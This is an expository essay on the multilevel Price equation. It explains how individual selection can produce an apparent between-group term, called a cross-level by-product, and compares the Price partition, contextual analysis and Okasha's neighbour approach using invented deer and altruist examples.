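# When individual selection looks like group selection: by-products in the multilevel Price equation

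## The Price equation and its split into between-group and within-group selection

The multilevel Price equation divides the effect of natural selection on a trait into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. Biologists often read the between-group part as group selection, the process in which some groups out-reproduce others because of what those groups are like. But the between-group part can be positive even when group membership makes no difference to any individual. For example, a herd of fast deer loses fewer members to wolves than a herd of slow deer, and will probably outlive it. This is true even if a deer's chance of escape depends only on its own speed, so that a fast deer would do equally well in either herd. The association between a herd's speed and its survival is then usually called a cross-level by-product, because it appears at one level but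 results from selection at another. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such by-products count as group selection.

The disagreement is part of a much older one about altruism, meaning behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring and others with more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, recounts that many biologists of the early twentieth century assumed that traits evolve for the good of the species. By the middle of the century, biologists had recognised that an individual's interests can conflict with those of its group, so altruism needed an explanation. Some proposed kin selection (altruists help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes), and others proposed group selection. Both camps could use the equation that George Price, an American chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972.

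### Fitness, covariance and the basic equation

Each individual has a trait value, z, and a fitness, w. The trait can be any measurable character, such as height or running speed, and fitness is the number of offspring the individual leaves. The trait can also be categorical. For example, Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives brown-eyed organisms a z of 1 and all others 0, so the average of z is the proportion with brown eyes.

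Selection acts on a trait when the trait is associated with fitness, and covariance measures this association. If z is an individual's trait value and w is its fitness, the covariance, Cov(w, z), is found by multiplying each individual's deviation from the average z by its deviation from the average w, then averaging these products over the population. It is positive if individuals with high z tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no linear trend. The equivalent formula Cov(w, z) = E(w·z) − E(w)·E(z), where E is the average over all individuals, is more convenient for derivations.

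The Price equation relates this covariance to the change in the average trait from one generation to the next:

mean(w) · Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here Δz is the average trait of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own trait. An individual with trait z contributes w offspring whose traits average z + Δz, so the average trait in the offspring generation is E(w·(z + Δz)) divided by E(w). Multiplying this average by E(w), which is mean(w), and subtracting mean(w)·E(z) gives mean(w) times the change in the average trait. This equals E(w·z) − E(w)·E(z), which is the covariance of w and z, plus E(w·Δz).

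In an invented example, three shrubs are 1, 2 and 3 metres tall and leave 1, 2 and 6 offspring, each exactly as tall as its parent. Average height is 2 metres and average fitness is 3. The products of the shrubs' deviations from these averages are 2, 0 and 3, so the covariance between height and fitness is 5/3. The nine offspring have an average height of 23/9 metres, an increase of 5/9. Multiplying this increase by the average fitness gives 5/3, which equals the covariance.

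Cov(w, z) is the selection term, the part of the change that comes from some parents leaving more offspring than others. The transmission term, E(w·Δz), covers every systematic difference between parents and offspring, whatever the cause. If poor soil left each young shrub 0.1 metres shorter than its parent, the transmission term would be −0.3 and the average height would rise by 0.1 metres less. The dispute over group selection concerns only the selection term, so from here on we assume that offspring have exactly their parents' trait. Δz is then zero for everyone, and the equation becomes mean(w)·Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z). Okasha and Gardner also divide every individual's fitness by the population average, which makes mean(w) equal 1 and removes it from the equation.

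The derivation contains no hypothesis about nature. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes the equation as a mathematically equivalent way of writing total evolutionary change, and believes he was the first to call it a tautology. Critics have since used that word against it. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to telling a footballer that one wins by scoring more goals than the opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection, not because it predicts its course. Both sides can agree with Bourrat's warning, in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, that we cannot infer the causes or mechanisms behind a change from an identity alone, which is the point that matters for the deer. Okasha likewise notes that a positive Cov(w, z) is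 evidence that the trait raises fitness, but that the trait may have no effect and merely accompany another that does.

### Dividing the covariance between and within groups

Now sort the population into groups of equal size. The group trait Z is the average of z over a group's members, and the group fitness W is the average of w. Inside any one group the formula for covariance applies as before, so the average of w·z in that group equals the covariance of w and z among its members plus W·Z. Averaging over all the groups gives

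E(w·z) = average within-group Cov(w, z) + E(W·Z)

Because the groups are equal in size, the average of W over groups is the population average of w, and likewise for Z and z. Subtracting E(w)·E(z) from the left side and the identical quantity E(W)·E(Z) from the right leaves

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average within-group Cov(w, z)

Cov(W, Z) is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with a high average trait also have high average fitness. The within-group term is the average, over groups, of the covariance between trait and fitness among members of the same group. This split is an instance of the law of total covariance, which holds for any two variables and any sorting into groups. Okasha remarks that the formalism would work even for groups that an investigator had drawn up arbitrarily, with no biological reality.

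When groups differ in size, each must be weighted by its number of members, both in the between-group covariance and in the average of the within-group covariances. For example, if one group has 90 individuals with z = 1 and two offspring each, and another has 10 individuals with z = 0 and one offspring each, the covariance across all 100 individuals is 0.09. There is no variation within either group, so the between-group term must also equal 0.09. With weights it does, but counting the two groups equally would give 0.25.

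Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the partition differently, by applying the Price equation to whole groups, as if each group were an individual with trait Z and fitness W. This explains why the partition seemed to them to be about levels. The selection term is then Cov(W, Z), and the transmission term is the average of W·ΔZ, where ΔZ is the change in the group's average trait. But a group is itself a population, so the Price equation applies again inside it, and W·ΔZ is the covariance of w and z among the group's members. The apparent imperfect transmission at the group level is therefore selection among individuals within the group. Frank calls this property recursion and treats it as the basis of all multilevel analysis. Khan notes in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a magazine article named after Hamilton's 1975 essay on the subject, that one level lower the covariance represents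 selection among individuals, and the remaining term covers events inside the genome such as meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of an organism's eggs or sperm.

### Why Price and Hamilton saw two kinds of selection

Price in 1972 and Hamilton in 1975 both interpreted Cov(W, Z) as the effect of group selection and the within-group term as the effect of individual selection. Michael Wade endorsed the same interpretation in 1985, although Okasha thinks he was later more sympathetic to contextual analysis, a rival method for testing whether the group trait helps predict an individual's fitness once the individual's own trait is known. In a recollection reprinted by Prosocial World (2022), Hamilton describes telling Price by telephone that a group-level extension of the formula had given him "a far better understanding of group selection" than he had ever had before.

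Okasha rejects this reading but gives a fair account of its appeal. If every group has the same fitness, or if group fitness is uncorrelated with group trait, there can hardly be group selection on the trait, and Cov(W, Z) is zero. If all members of each group have the same fitness, there is no selection within groups, and the within-group term is zero. A zero within-group term does not guarantee that there is no selection within groups, however, because selection that favours tall members in some groups and short members in others can average out to zero while being strong in every group. If group selection means selection between groups, and individual selection means selection between members of the same group, the partition seems to measure each.

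The partition is even more appealing when the trait is altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys that make alarm calls. Callers do worse than silent members of their group, but groups with many callers survive better than groups with few. The within-group term is therefore negative and the between-group term positive, and calling spreads if the between-group term is larger in magnitude.

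In a hypothetical population of two groups of five, altruists have z = 1 and everyone else has z = 0. Each individual would have 2 offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist has 1 fewer offspring as a result of helping, and each of the other four members of its group has 2 more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists among the five members | 4 | 1 |
| Offspring of each altruist | 7 | 1 |
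| Offspring of each non-altruist | 10 | 4 |
| Group trait Z | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group fitness W | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Covariance of w and z inside the group | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Share of altruists among the offspring | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The altruists' share falls within both groups. In the population as a whole it rises, from 50% of the parents to 29 of the 55 offspring, or about 53%, because group A contributes more than twice as many offspring as group B. The between-group term is 0.63 and the within-group term is −0.48, for a total of 0.15. If each altruist gives half as much help, adding only 1 to each companion's total, the terms become 0.27 and −0.32, and altruism declines.

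Hamilton worked out where the balance tips. In his model, which Khan goes through step by step, an altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units to the joint fitness of the other members of its group. Let F be the correlation in type between two members picked at random from the same group, and p the proportion of altruists in the population. Each individual loses k if it is an altruist and gains K times the share of altruists among its companions. The covariance between its own type and that share is F·p(1 − p), so that

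Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p)·(K·F − k)

and altruism spreads when K/k > 1/F. In the invented example F is 0.2, so K must be more than five times k; it was eight times k in the version where altruism spread and four times k in the version where it declined.

When groups form at random, F is zero and the formula gives a covariance of −k·p(1 − p), which is negative however large K is. Chance still makes some groups richer in altruists than others, so the between-group term is positive as long as K exceeds k, but it is never large enough to offset the loss within groups. The two terms of the partition let biologists say when a benefit to the group can outweigh a cost to the individual, which is a good part of what they wanted from a theory of group selection.

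The term "individual selection" is ambiguous. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, follows Price and Hamilton in formally defining group selection as Cov(W, Z), but does not call the within-group term "individual selection", because the name could equally apply to the undivided Cov(w, z), which also describes differences in fitness among individuals. In this wider sense, individual selection may contribute to both terms of the partition, so a positive between-group term is not evidence of anything besides individual selection.

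### Two ways to count the fitness of a group

So far, a group's fitness has been the average number of offspring per member. Biologists use this definition in multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), which tracks the frequencies of different types of individual. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of offspring groups it produces, and biologists track the frequencies of different types of group. The two measures can rank groups differently when group size varies. Suppose there are two colonies of ten insects. The first leaves 60 offspring, who form one new colony, and the second leaves 40, who form four colonies of ten. The first colony is fitter under MLS1 and the second is fitter under MLS2.

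Gardner hopes to abolish the distinction by breaking down a group's reproductive success, on either measure, into the contributions of its individual members. Whether or not that succeeds, the dispute over the deer concerns MLS1, where W is by definition the mean of the members' own w. A herd can therefore have high fitness simply because it contains deer that would have been fit anywhere.

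## How individual selection alone produces a between-group term

The size of this effect is easy to work out when fitness rises in a straight line with an individual's own trait and depends on nothing else:

w = a + bz

Here a is the fitness of an individual whose trait value is zero, and b is the number of extra offspring that come with each extra unit of the trait. The formula has no term for the group, so two individuals with the same z have the same fitness whichever groups they are in. We call fitness of this form own-trait fitness.

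To find the between-group term, average both sides of the formula over the members of one group. The average of w is W, the average of z is Z, and a and b are the same for everyone, so

W = a + bZ

Group fitness therefore rises with the group trait at the same rate, b, at which individual fitness rises with the individual trait. The constant a does not affect a covariance, and b simply multiplies it. Since the covariance of Z with itself is its variance, Var(Z), this leaves

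Cov(W, Z) = b·Var(Z)

The same reasoning applies inside each group, where the covariance of w and z among the members is b times the variance of z among them. Averaging over groups gives

within-group term = b · (average within-group variance of z)

The two terms add up to b·Var(z), because the total variance of a trait is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within groups. If we now divide the between-group term by this total, b cancels out:

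between-group share = Var(Z) / Var(z)

Fitness no longer appears in the formula. Anyone who knew each deer's herd and running speed could calculate the share before any wolves arrived. A stronger advantage to speed would increase both terms in proportion, leaving the share unchanged. If speed were a handicap, both terms would be negative, but the share would still be the same. The between-group share depends on how the deer are sorted into herds, and it can be large even if the herds have no effect on their members.

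### How much comes from chance

Suppose a large population is divided at random into groups of n. A group's deviation from the population average is the sum of its members' deviations divided by n. Squaring it gives the sum of the members' squared deviations, plus the products of each member's deviation with every other member's, all divided by n². The products average zero, because a deer's speed doesn't predict its companions' speed. The squared deviations average Var(z), and there are n of them, so the expected variance between groups is n·Var(z)/n², or Var(z)/n. The expected between-group share of selection is therefore 1/n, which is a quarter in groups of four and one per cent in groups of a hundred.

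By-products would be a minor nuisance in large groups if animals always sorted themselves at random. But often like joins like, and then the products no longer average zero. Each averages F·Var(z), where F is the correlation between two members of the same group that appeared in Hamilton's model of altruism. There are n(n − 1) such products, so the expected share becomes

1/n + F·(n − 1)/n

which is close to F when groups are large. With an F of 0.2, herds of a hundred would have a between-group share of about 21% instead of 1%. This is awkward for anyone hoping to find group selection in the data, because altruism spreads in Hamilton's model only if F is positive and large enough. The populations in which group selection has the best chance of favouring altruism are therefore also those in which an ordinary individual advantage produces a large between-group term.

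### Twelve deer in three herds

In an invented population of twelve deer, six are fast (z = 1) and leave three offspring each, and six are slow (z = 0) and leave one each. This is own-trait fitness with a = 1 and b = 2. The deer live in three herds of four, and the table compares three ways of sorting the fast deer into herds to show how much the sorting matters.

| Fast deer in the three herds | 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 2 and 4 | 2, 2 and 2 |
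|---|---|---|---|
| Group fitness W of the herds | 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 2 and 2 |
| Between-group term | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Within-group term | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Between-group share | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Fast fraction among the parents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast fraction among the offspring | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The herds have one, two and three fast deer, so their Z values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average squared deviation from 0.5 is 0.0417, and doubling it gives the between-group term of 0.083. The variances of z within the herds are 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875. Their average is 0.208, and doubling it gives the within-group term of 0.417.

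All three arrangements have a total covariance of 0.5. Dividing this by the average fitness of 2 gives an increase of 0.25 in the fast fraction, from 0.50 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same answer, since 18 of the 24 offspring come from fast parents. But someone who equated the between-group term with group selection would conclude that group selection caused two thirds of the increase in one arrangement and none of it in another, even though each deer left the same number of offspring in both.

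Most ways of sorting these twelve deer into herds produce a positive between-group term. There are 34,650 ways to assign them to three labelled herds of four. About 62% of these split the fast deer 1, 2 and 3 among the herds, and another 14% split them more unevenly, giving a between-group share of at least half. The term is zero only when every herd has two fast deer, which happens in 23% of the assignments. The average share over all the assignments is 2/11, a little below the 1/4 given by the formula for a large population, because in such a small population every fast deer in one herd leaves fewer for the others.

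Unlike the deer, the altruists of the previous section do better or worse depending on how they are grouped. Their share rose to about 53% when four of the five lived together. If one group had three altruists and the other had two, with the same costs and benefits, the altruists would have only 21 of the 55 offspring, or 38%. An altruist's fitness depends on its companions, so we cannot predict what happens to altruism without knowing who lives with whom, whereas we can predict what happens to the deer without knowing their herds.

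In *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, Heisler and Damuth (1987) used this difference to argue against equating the between-group term with group selection. According to Okasha, they argued that most biologists would say there is no group selection if the system's evolution can be predicted without taking group structure into account. They still thought groups could matter. Their article starts from the premise that an individual's fitness depends on its ecological, genetic and social context, and they wanted a method to identify which contexts matter.

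### From Williams's deer to Okasha's by-products

The idea predates the Price equation. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, the American biologist George C. Williams contrasted a "herd of fleet deer" with a "fleet herd of deer". Bourrat (2016) explains in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* that the fleetness and success of a herd of fleet deer are only the sum of what its members can do. Williams called such a herd's advantage a fortuitous group benefit rather than a group adaptation.

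Williams was mainly interested in what traits are for. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2011) recall his example of earthworms, which improve the soil as they feed. The worm's gut evolved because it helped individual worms extract food. It is not an adaptation for improving soil, which is a side effect. Sober and Wilson disagree with Williams about how important group selection is, but they accept this distinction and the principle, which they name after him, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. A herd's benefit from having fast members is not evidence of group selection or group adaptation.

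Sober had already applied the point about adaptation to selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined organisms whose fitness increases with their own height and does not depend on the rest of their group. Groups of tall organisms are then fitter, on average, than groups of short ones, although any two organisms of the same height do equally well whichever group they are in. Sober concluded that differences in fitness between groups are not sufficient for group selection. Okasha points out that this example, although Sober was not writing about the Price equation, is an immediate problem for anyone who uses the equation to measure group selection.

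In *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, Wade (1985) used the covariance approach to compare four kinds of model within one framework. That same year, Leonard Nunney criticised the approach for treating differences between groups as group selection even when the groups had no effect on their members. Heisler and Damuth raised the same objection in 1987.

Okasha named the effect a cross-level by-product in his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. The name is useful because it does not limit the problem to herds, or even to groups of organisms. In a review of the book, Kaplan sums up the difficulty with Sober's height example by calling the Price equation statistically correct but causally misleading. It remains in dispute whether the equation itself is at fault or only a careless reading of it. Either way, with linear own-trait fitness, the between-group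 term is nonzero whenever b is nonzero and the groups differ in their average trait.

### By-products that run downwards

Group selection can also produce a by-product at the individual level. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) quotes a case of Sober's in which lions choose which zebra herds to attack by the herd's average speed. A slow zebra is then relatively safe in a fast herd, and a fast zebra is in danger in a slow one. Fast zebras still do better on average because more of them live in fast herds. Speed and fitness are therefore associated among individuals, but only as a by-product of the lions' choice between herds.

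Suppose the same twelve deer live in herds with one, two and three fast members, as before, but the wolves now choose between herds and every deer in a herd runs the same risk. Let each deer have 1 + 2Z offspring, whatever its own speed. Deer in the three herds then have 1.5, 2 and 2.5 offspring each. Fast deer average 2.17 and slow deer 1.83, so the covariance between speed and fitness across all twelve is 0.083, even though a deer's speed benefits its companions as much as itself.

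These herds have the same group fitness as when the wolves chased individuals, and the between-group term is still 0.083, so we cannot infer from that term alone which kind of hunting took place. In this example we can infer it from the within-group term, which was 0.417 then and is zero now because all the members of a herd share the same Z and the same fitness. A downward by-product like this one affects the undivided covariance, Cov(w, z), but leaves the within-group term at zero. An upward by-product contributes directly to the between-group term, which is why the debate has concentrated on that term.

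The within-group term cannot reveal individual selection if every herd is uniform. In *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, a review of Okasha's book, Sober (2008) describes two groups of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow. The fast group is less likely to go extinct, and all the variance in fitness is between the groups. On the usual reading of the Price equation, this is group selection without individual selection, but each fast zebra may simply have outrun its predators. The trait and fitness values could have been identical if the lions had instead chosen which herd to attack by comparing average speeds. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how lions hunt, or to put a slow zebra in the fast herd and see how it fared.

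Genes provide a more realistic case of a downward by-product. Okasha notes that a population of organisms with two copies of each gene has the same formal structure as a population of groups, with each organism as a group and its two copies of a gene as the members. Suppose one variant of a gene makes deer fast. In a deer with one copy of each variant, fair meiosis passes both on equally often, so neither has an advantage inside the deer. The slow variant also benefits from sharing a body with the fast one. But the fast variant leaves more copies across the population, because deer that carry it escape predators more often.

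If we apply the covariance approach one level down, all of this is selection between organisms, and selection between genes occurs only when one copy of a gene gets into more than its fair share of the eggs or sperm. Okasha finds this conclusion quite plausible. Some biologists, including the early Richard Dawkins, tended to say that all selection is selection of genes, but Okasha thinks this confuses the product of selection with the process. When wolves catch some deer and not others, the frequencies of genes change, but the selection is between deer.

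### Why herd speed is harder to discount than a correlated trait

Biologists knew that covariances could mislead long before they considered levels of selection. In an example from Shelton and Michod, coloration affects fitness and weight does not, but weight is correlated with coloration, so it also covaries with fitness.

For such cases, Sober's 1984 book distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, and *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) restates the distinction. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. His example is a sorting toy that lets marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles reach the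 bottom. This is selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness because the marbles get through due to their shape, not their colour.

Williams's deer seem to fit this pattern. Selection for speed in individual deer results in selection of fast herds. This is a fair description of what happened, and it explains why many people think the herd's speed merely accompanies the trait under selection, like the redness of the marbles. But Shelton and Michod think such correlations, which rarely cause conceptual difficulty at a single level, are more of a problem when there are two levels.

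One reason is that the individual trait z and the group trait Z are correlated by definition, because Z is the average of z. The covariance between a deer's own speed and its herd's average speed equals Var(Z), so it is positive whenever the herds' averages differ. Okasha observes that the only way to remove the correlation is to give every group the same average, which leaves no differences between groups to explain. By contrast, the correlations with colour depend on the particular population. We could make a green round marble that would pass through the toy, and a breeder might produce heavy animals of every colour.

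Herd speed also differs from redness in what happens when the supposedly idle trait changes. Painting a square marble red does not help it through a round hole, but raising a herd's average speed helps the herd, because it requires making some members faster or replacing them with faster ones. Under linear own-trait fitness, W rises by b for each unit increase in Z. By this test, the herd's speed affects the herd's fitness. It does not affect the fitness of a deer whose own speed stays the same, which is the comparison that Sober, and Heisler and Damuth, care about. The marble case has only one outcome to explain, which marbles get through, while the deer case has both individual fitness and its average, herd fitness. People can therefore agree on every fact about the wolves and still disagree about whether the fast herd was selected for its speed.

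It is also hard to separate a deer's own trait from its herd's, because the deer is part of the herd. In a herd of four, each deer's speed counts for a quarter of the herd's average speed, Z. If a higher average protected the herd's members, a fast deer would partly protect itself by raising that average. Bourrat argues that the effect of a group trait on an individual therefore always includes some of the individual's effect on itself, and that separating the two fully would require comparing each individual with the other members of its group only. The overlap is one per cent in a herd of a hundred, but it is half when the group is a single deer and its members are the two copies of a gene.

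## Separating the effect of the group from the effect of the individual's own trait

We can find out whether a herd affects its members by comparing deer that run equally fast but live in different herds. Contextual analysis makes this comparison for a whole population at once. Heisler and Damuth borrowed it from the social sciences, where it can show, for example, whether pupils with able classmates do better than their own ability would predict.

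Heisler and Damuth combined it with a technique that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold had published in 1983 for populations without groups. When several traits are correlated, a biologist can regress fitness on all of them together to distinguish the traits that affect fitness from those that are only correlated with them. Heisler and Damuth treated the group's trait as one more trait of each individual. A deer then has two traits, its own speed and the average speed of its herd, and either might affect how many offspring it leaves.

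### Comparing like with like

The regression is

w = a + β1·z + β2·Z + error

β1 is the difference in fitness associated with one extra unit of the individual's own trait, among individuals whose groups have the same average trait. β2 is the difference in fitness associated with one extra unit of the group average, among individuals with the same trait. The error is the part of an individual's fitness that the formula does not predict, and we choose a, β1 and β2 to minimize the average squared error.

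β2 is a partial regression coefficient, which differs from a simple one. Suppose we plot the offspring of each of the twelve deer against the average speed of its herd, ignoring its own speed. The best-fitting line rises by 2 offspring per unit of Z, because the faster herds contain more fast deer. This is the simple regression. For the partial regression we plot fast and slow deer separately. Fast deer leave three offspring in every herd and slow deer leave one, so both lines are flat and β2 is zero. As Okasha explains, the herd's speed helps us predict a deer's fitness only as long as we don't know the deer's own speed.

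The group character could be something other than an average, such as the density of the group, or the regression could include several characters. But the comparison with the Price partition is simplest when the group character is Z.

To turn the regression into a partition of selection, we substitute it for w in Cov(w, z). The constant a has no covariance with anything, and the least-squares method guarantees that the error is uncorrelated with z. The covariance of z with itself is Var(z), and its covariance with Z is Var(Z), so

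Cov(w, z) = β1·Var(z) + β2·Var(Z)

Supporters of contextual analysis read β1·Var(z) as the effect of individual selection and β2·Var(Z) as the effect of group selection. The group term is zero if β2 is zero or if every group has the same average trait value. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) treats a group effect on fitness as more basic than group selection, because the effect produces selection only when groups differ in that average.

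### The size of the by-product

Averaging the regression over the members of one group gives W = a + (β1 + β2)·Z plus the group's average error. Least squares also makes the error uncorrelated with Z, so the Price between-group term is

Cov(W, Z) = (β1 + β2)·Var(Z)

Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, obtains the same result in the notation of costs, benefits and relatedness. Subtracting it from the total leaves β1·(Var(z) − Var(Z)) for the within-group term, and Var(z) − Var(Z) is just the average variance within groups. We can therefore find both coefficients from quantities that already appear in the Price partition:

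β1 = within-group term / average within-group variance

β2 = Cov(W, Z) / Var(Z) − β1

β1 is the pooled within-group slope, the slope we get by comparing individuals only with members of their own group and then combining the comparisons. Cov(W, Z)/Var(Z) is the between-group slope, the rate at which group fitness rises with the group trait. β2 is the between-group slope minus the within-group slope. If groups differ in fitness by exactly as much as their members' own traits would lead us to expect, the slopes are equal and there is no group effect left to find.

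The Price between-group term is (β1 + β2)·Var(Z) and the contextual group term is β2·Var(Z). The difference between them is the cross-level by-product, on this account:

by-product = β1·Var(Z)

For the herds with one, two and three fast deer, the within-group slope is 0.417/0.208 and the between-group slope is 0.083/0.0417. Both equal 2, so β2 is zero, the by-product is the entire between-group term, and the contextual partition assigns the whole covariance of 0.5 to individual selection. We get the same answer for the herds with none, two and four fast deer, although the between-group share there was two thirds. When the wolves chose between herds instead, the within-group slope was zero and the between-group slope was 2, so β2 is 2 and the partition assigns the whole covariance to group selection. Goodnight (2005) reports in *Multilevel selection* that he and his colleagues checked the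 method against general models of these two situations and that its classification of both matched intuition.

The by-product can also be negative. In the two groups of five, each altruist had three fewer offspring than the non-altruists in its group, so β1 is −3. Group fitness rose from 3.4 to 7.6 as Z rose from 0.2 to 0.8, a slope of 7, so β2 is 7 − (−3) = 10. With a Var(Z) of 0.09, the contextual group term is 0.90, whereas the Price between-group term was 0.63. On the contextual account, the Price partition therefore understates group selection for altruism, because the altruists' lower individual fitness reduces the fitness of groups that contain many of them.

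Contextual analysis cannot separate the group's effect from the individual's when every group is uniform. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, uses a version of Sober's height example in which everyone in a group has the same height, and says that contextual analysis correctly finds β2 to be zero. But z and Z are then equal for every individual, so the data cannot show how much of the slope is due to each. The method works only in the less extreme version in his footnote, where heights vary within groups as well as between them.

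Even when traits vary within groups, β1 and β2 are not independent. Bourrat considers two groups of two individuals, with traits of 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. Own trait and group trait contribute equally to fitness, so both coefficients are 0.25 after he divides fitness by its average. He then changes the trait of one member of the second group from 2 to 1 without changing anyone's fitness. β1 falls to 0.15, but β2 rises to 0.85, because the second group's average trait is now lower and the same difference in group fitness goes with a smaller difference in Z. In a small study, mismeasuring one animal could shift both coefficients in this way.

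### Leaving the individual out of its own group

Bourrat argues that contextual analysis does not remove the by-product completely, because a deer's own speed is part of its herd's average. An individual can interact with its neighbours, but it makes no sense for it to interact with itself as well. Okasha developed an alternative, which he called the neighbour approach, from an idea of Nunney's. It replaces the group average, Z, with X, the average trait of the other members of the group.

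In groups of n, the group's total is the individual's own trait plus the traits of its n − 1 companions:

n·Z = z + (n − 1)·X

Dividing by n and substituting for Z in the contextual regression gives

w = a + (β1 + β2/n)·z + (β2·(n − 1)/n)·X + error

The coefficient on the individual's own trait becomes β1 + β2/n, where β2/n is the benefit or harm that the individual does to itself by changing the group average. The coefficient on its companions' average is β2 − β2/n. As group size n increases, these coefficients approach β1 and β2, so the choice between the two methods matters most in small groups.

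The error is the same in both regressions, so they predict fitness equally well and no statistical test of fit can tell us which to use. They also agree about whether there is any group effect, because β2·(n − 1)/n is zero only when β2 is. They disagree about how large it is. The neighbour partition is

Cov(w, z) = (β1 + β2/n)·Var(z) + (β2·(n − 1)/n)·Cov(X, z)

and the table compares it with the other two. In each cell, the first number is the part that the method assigns to the individual's own trait, or to selection within groups, and the second is the part that it assigns to the group or to companions.

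| | Price partition | Contextual analysis | Neighbour approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves chase individual deer | 0.417 and 0.083 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Wolves choose between herds | 0 and 0.083 | 0 and 0.083 | 0.125 and −0.042 |
| Altruists in two groups of five | −0.48 and 0.63 | −0.75 and 0.90 | −0.25 and 0.40 |

The neighbour approach describes the altruists more naturally. Its coefficients are −3 + 10/5 = −1 and 10 × 4/5 = 8. An altruist loses 1 offspring by helping and gives its four companions 8 in total, which are the quantities −k and K in Hamilton's model. In contextual analysis the coefficient on the altruist's own trait is −3, because we hold the group average fixed. If a non-altruist became an altruist and the average stayed the same, one of its companions would have to stop helping. The new altruist would lose 1 offspring by helping and another 2 by having one fewer helper.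 Lehtonen points out that the neighbour regression is the same as the one behind the usual form of kin selection theory, which considers an individual's relatives but not the individual itself. The neighbour regression also works in populations without separate groups, provided we know who each individual's neighbours are.

The neighbour approach does less well with wolves that choose between herds. It assigns more than the whole covariance to the deer's own speed and a negative amount to its companions' speed, even though fast companions protect a deer. This happens because a deer is never its own companion. In these three herds, on average 44% of a fast deer's companions are fast, compared with 56% of a slow deer's, so slow deer get more of the benefit of fast companions. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the wolves respond to the average speed of the whole herd. Including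 the individual in the group average seems right when the environment acts on that average, but leaving it out seems better when individuals affect each other directly, as the altruists do.

### Okasha's argument for partial regression

Okasha compares two possible requirements for group selection. On the Price reading, group selection requires a nonzero simple regression of fitness on the group trait, which means that groups with different traits contribute differently to the next generation. On the contextual reading, the partial regression must be nonzero, so differences in the group trait must be among the causes of differences in individual fitness.

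A defender of the Price reading could reply that there is group selection among the deer and that this isn't a problem, but Okasha finds this implausible. Much of biologists' interest in group selection came from its potential to explain altruism, and an altruist by definition changes the fitness of others in its group. He accepts that group selection can also act on traits that aren't altruistic. But if it can act where groups have no effect on their members, the concept is no longer connected to the problem that made it interesting.

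His other argument is that the by-product is a special case of a problem biologists already know how to handle. Since Karl Pearson's work in 1903, they have recognised that selection on one trait changes any trait correlated with it. If individual and group selection are separate forces acting on the same trait, we should control for one when measuring the other, just as we would control for coloration when asking whether weight affects fitness. This seems to me the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how people have used the words "group selection". But it requires treating the group trait as a separate possible cause, which is harder to accept for an average than for a trait like weight.

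Okasha admits that the contextual approach gives an odd result when applied to genes inside organisms. In his example, organisms with two copies of gene A leave 16 gametes, those with two copies of B leave 8, and those with one of each leave 12, of which 8 carry A. Each copy of A therefore leaves 8 copies and each copy of B leaves 4, whatever organism they are in. This makes β2 zero and means that all the selection is between genes, even though some organisms are twice as fertile as others. Okasha replies that the analogy between genes and group members is imperfect. A group's fitness derives from the fitness of its members, but a gene's fitness derives from that of the organism carrying it, so he considers the absence of a higher-level effect on genes a numerical coincidence. The reply is reasonable, but it means giving up hope of a single method that works at every level.

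He does not think his arguments settle the matter, since anyone can define "group selection" as they choose. In a separate article, *Multilevel selection and the partitioning of covariance* (2004), he found none of the three methods fully satisfactory. The Price partition counts by-products as group selection, and the other two can indicate group selection when all groups are equally fit, as they are under soft selection.

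Okasha also warns that a nonzero β2 is at most a necessary condition for group selection, not a sufficient one, because group selection is supposed to be a causal process and no purely statistical criterion can establish a cause. Sober's own causal test was whether an organism with a given trait would have a different chance of surviving and reproducing if we moved it to a group with a different group trait. We would expect a nonzero β2 if it did, but β2 can also be nonzero for other reasons. For example, fitness may be a nonlinear function of the individual's own trait, or the members of a group may share something that the biologist has not measured.

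### When group members share an unmeasured cause

Suppose the wolves chase individual deer again, but the three herds live on different pastures. The herd with one fast deer has poor grass, the herd with two has better grass, and the herd with three has the best. The grass adds 0, 0.5 and 1 offspring, respectively, to each deer's total, whether the deer is fast or slow. The herds' average fitness is then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

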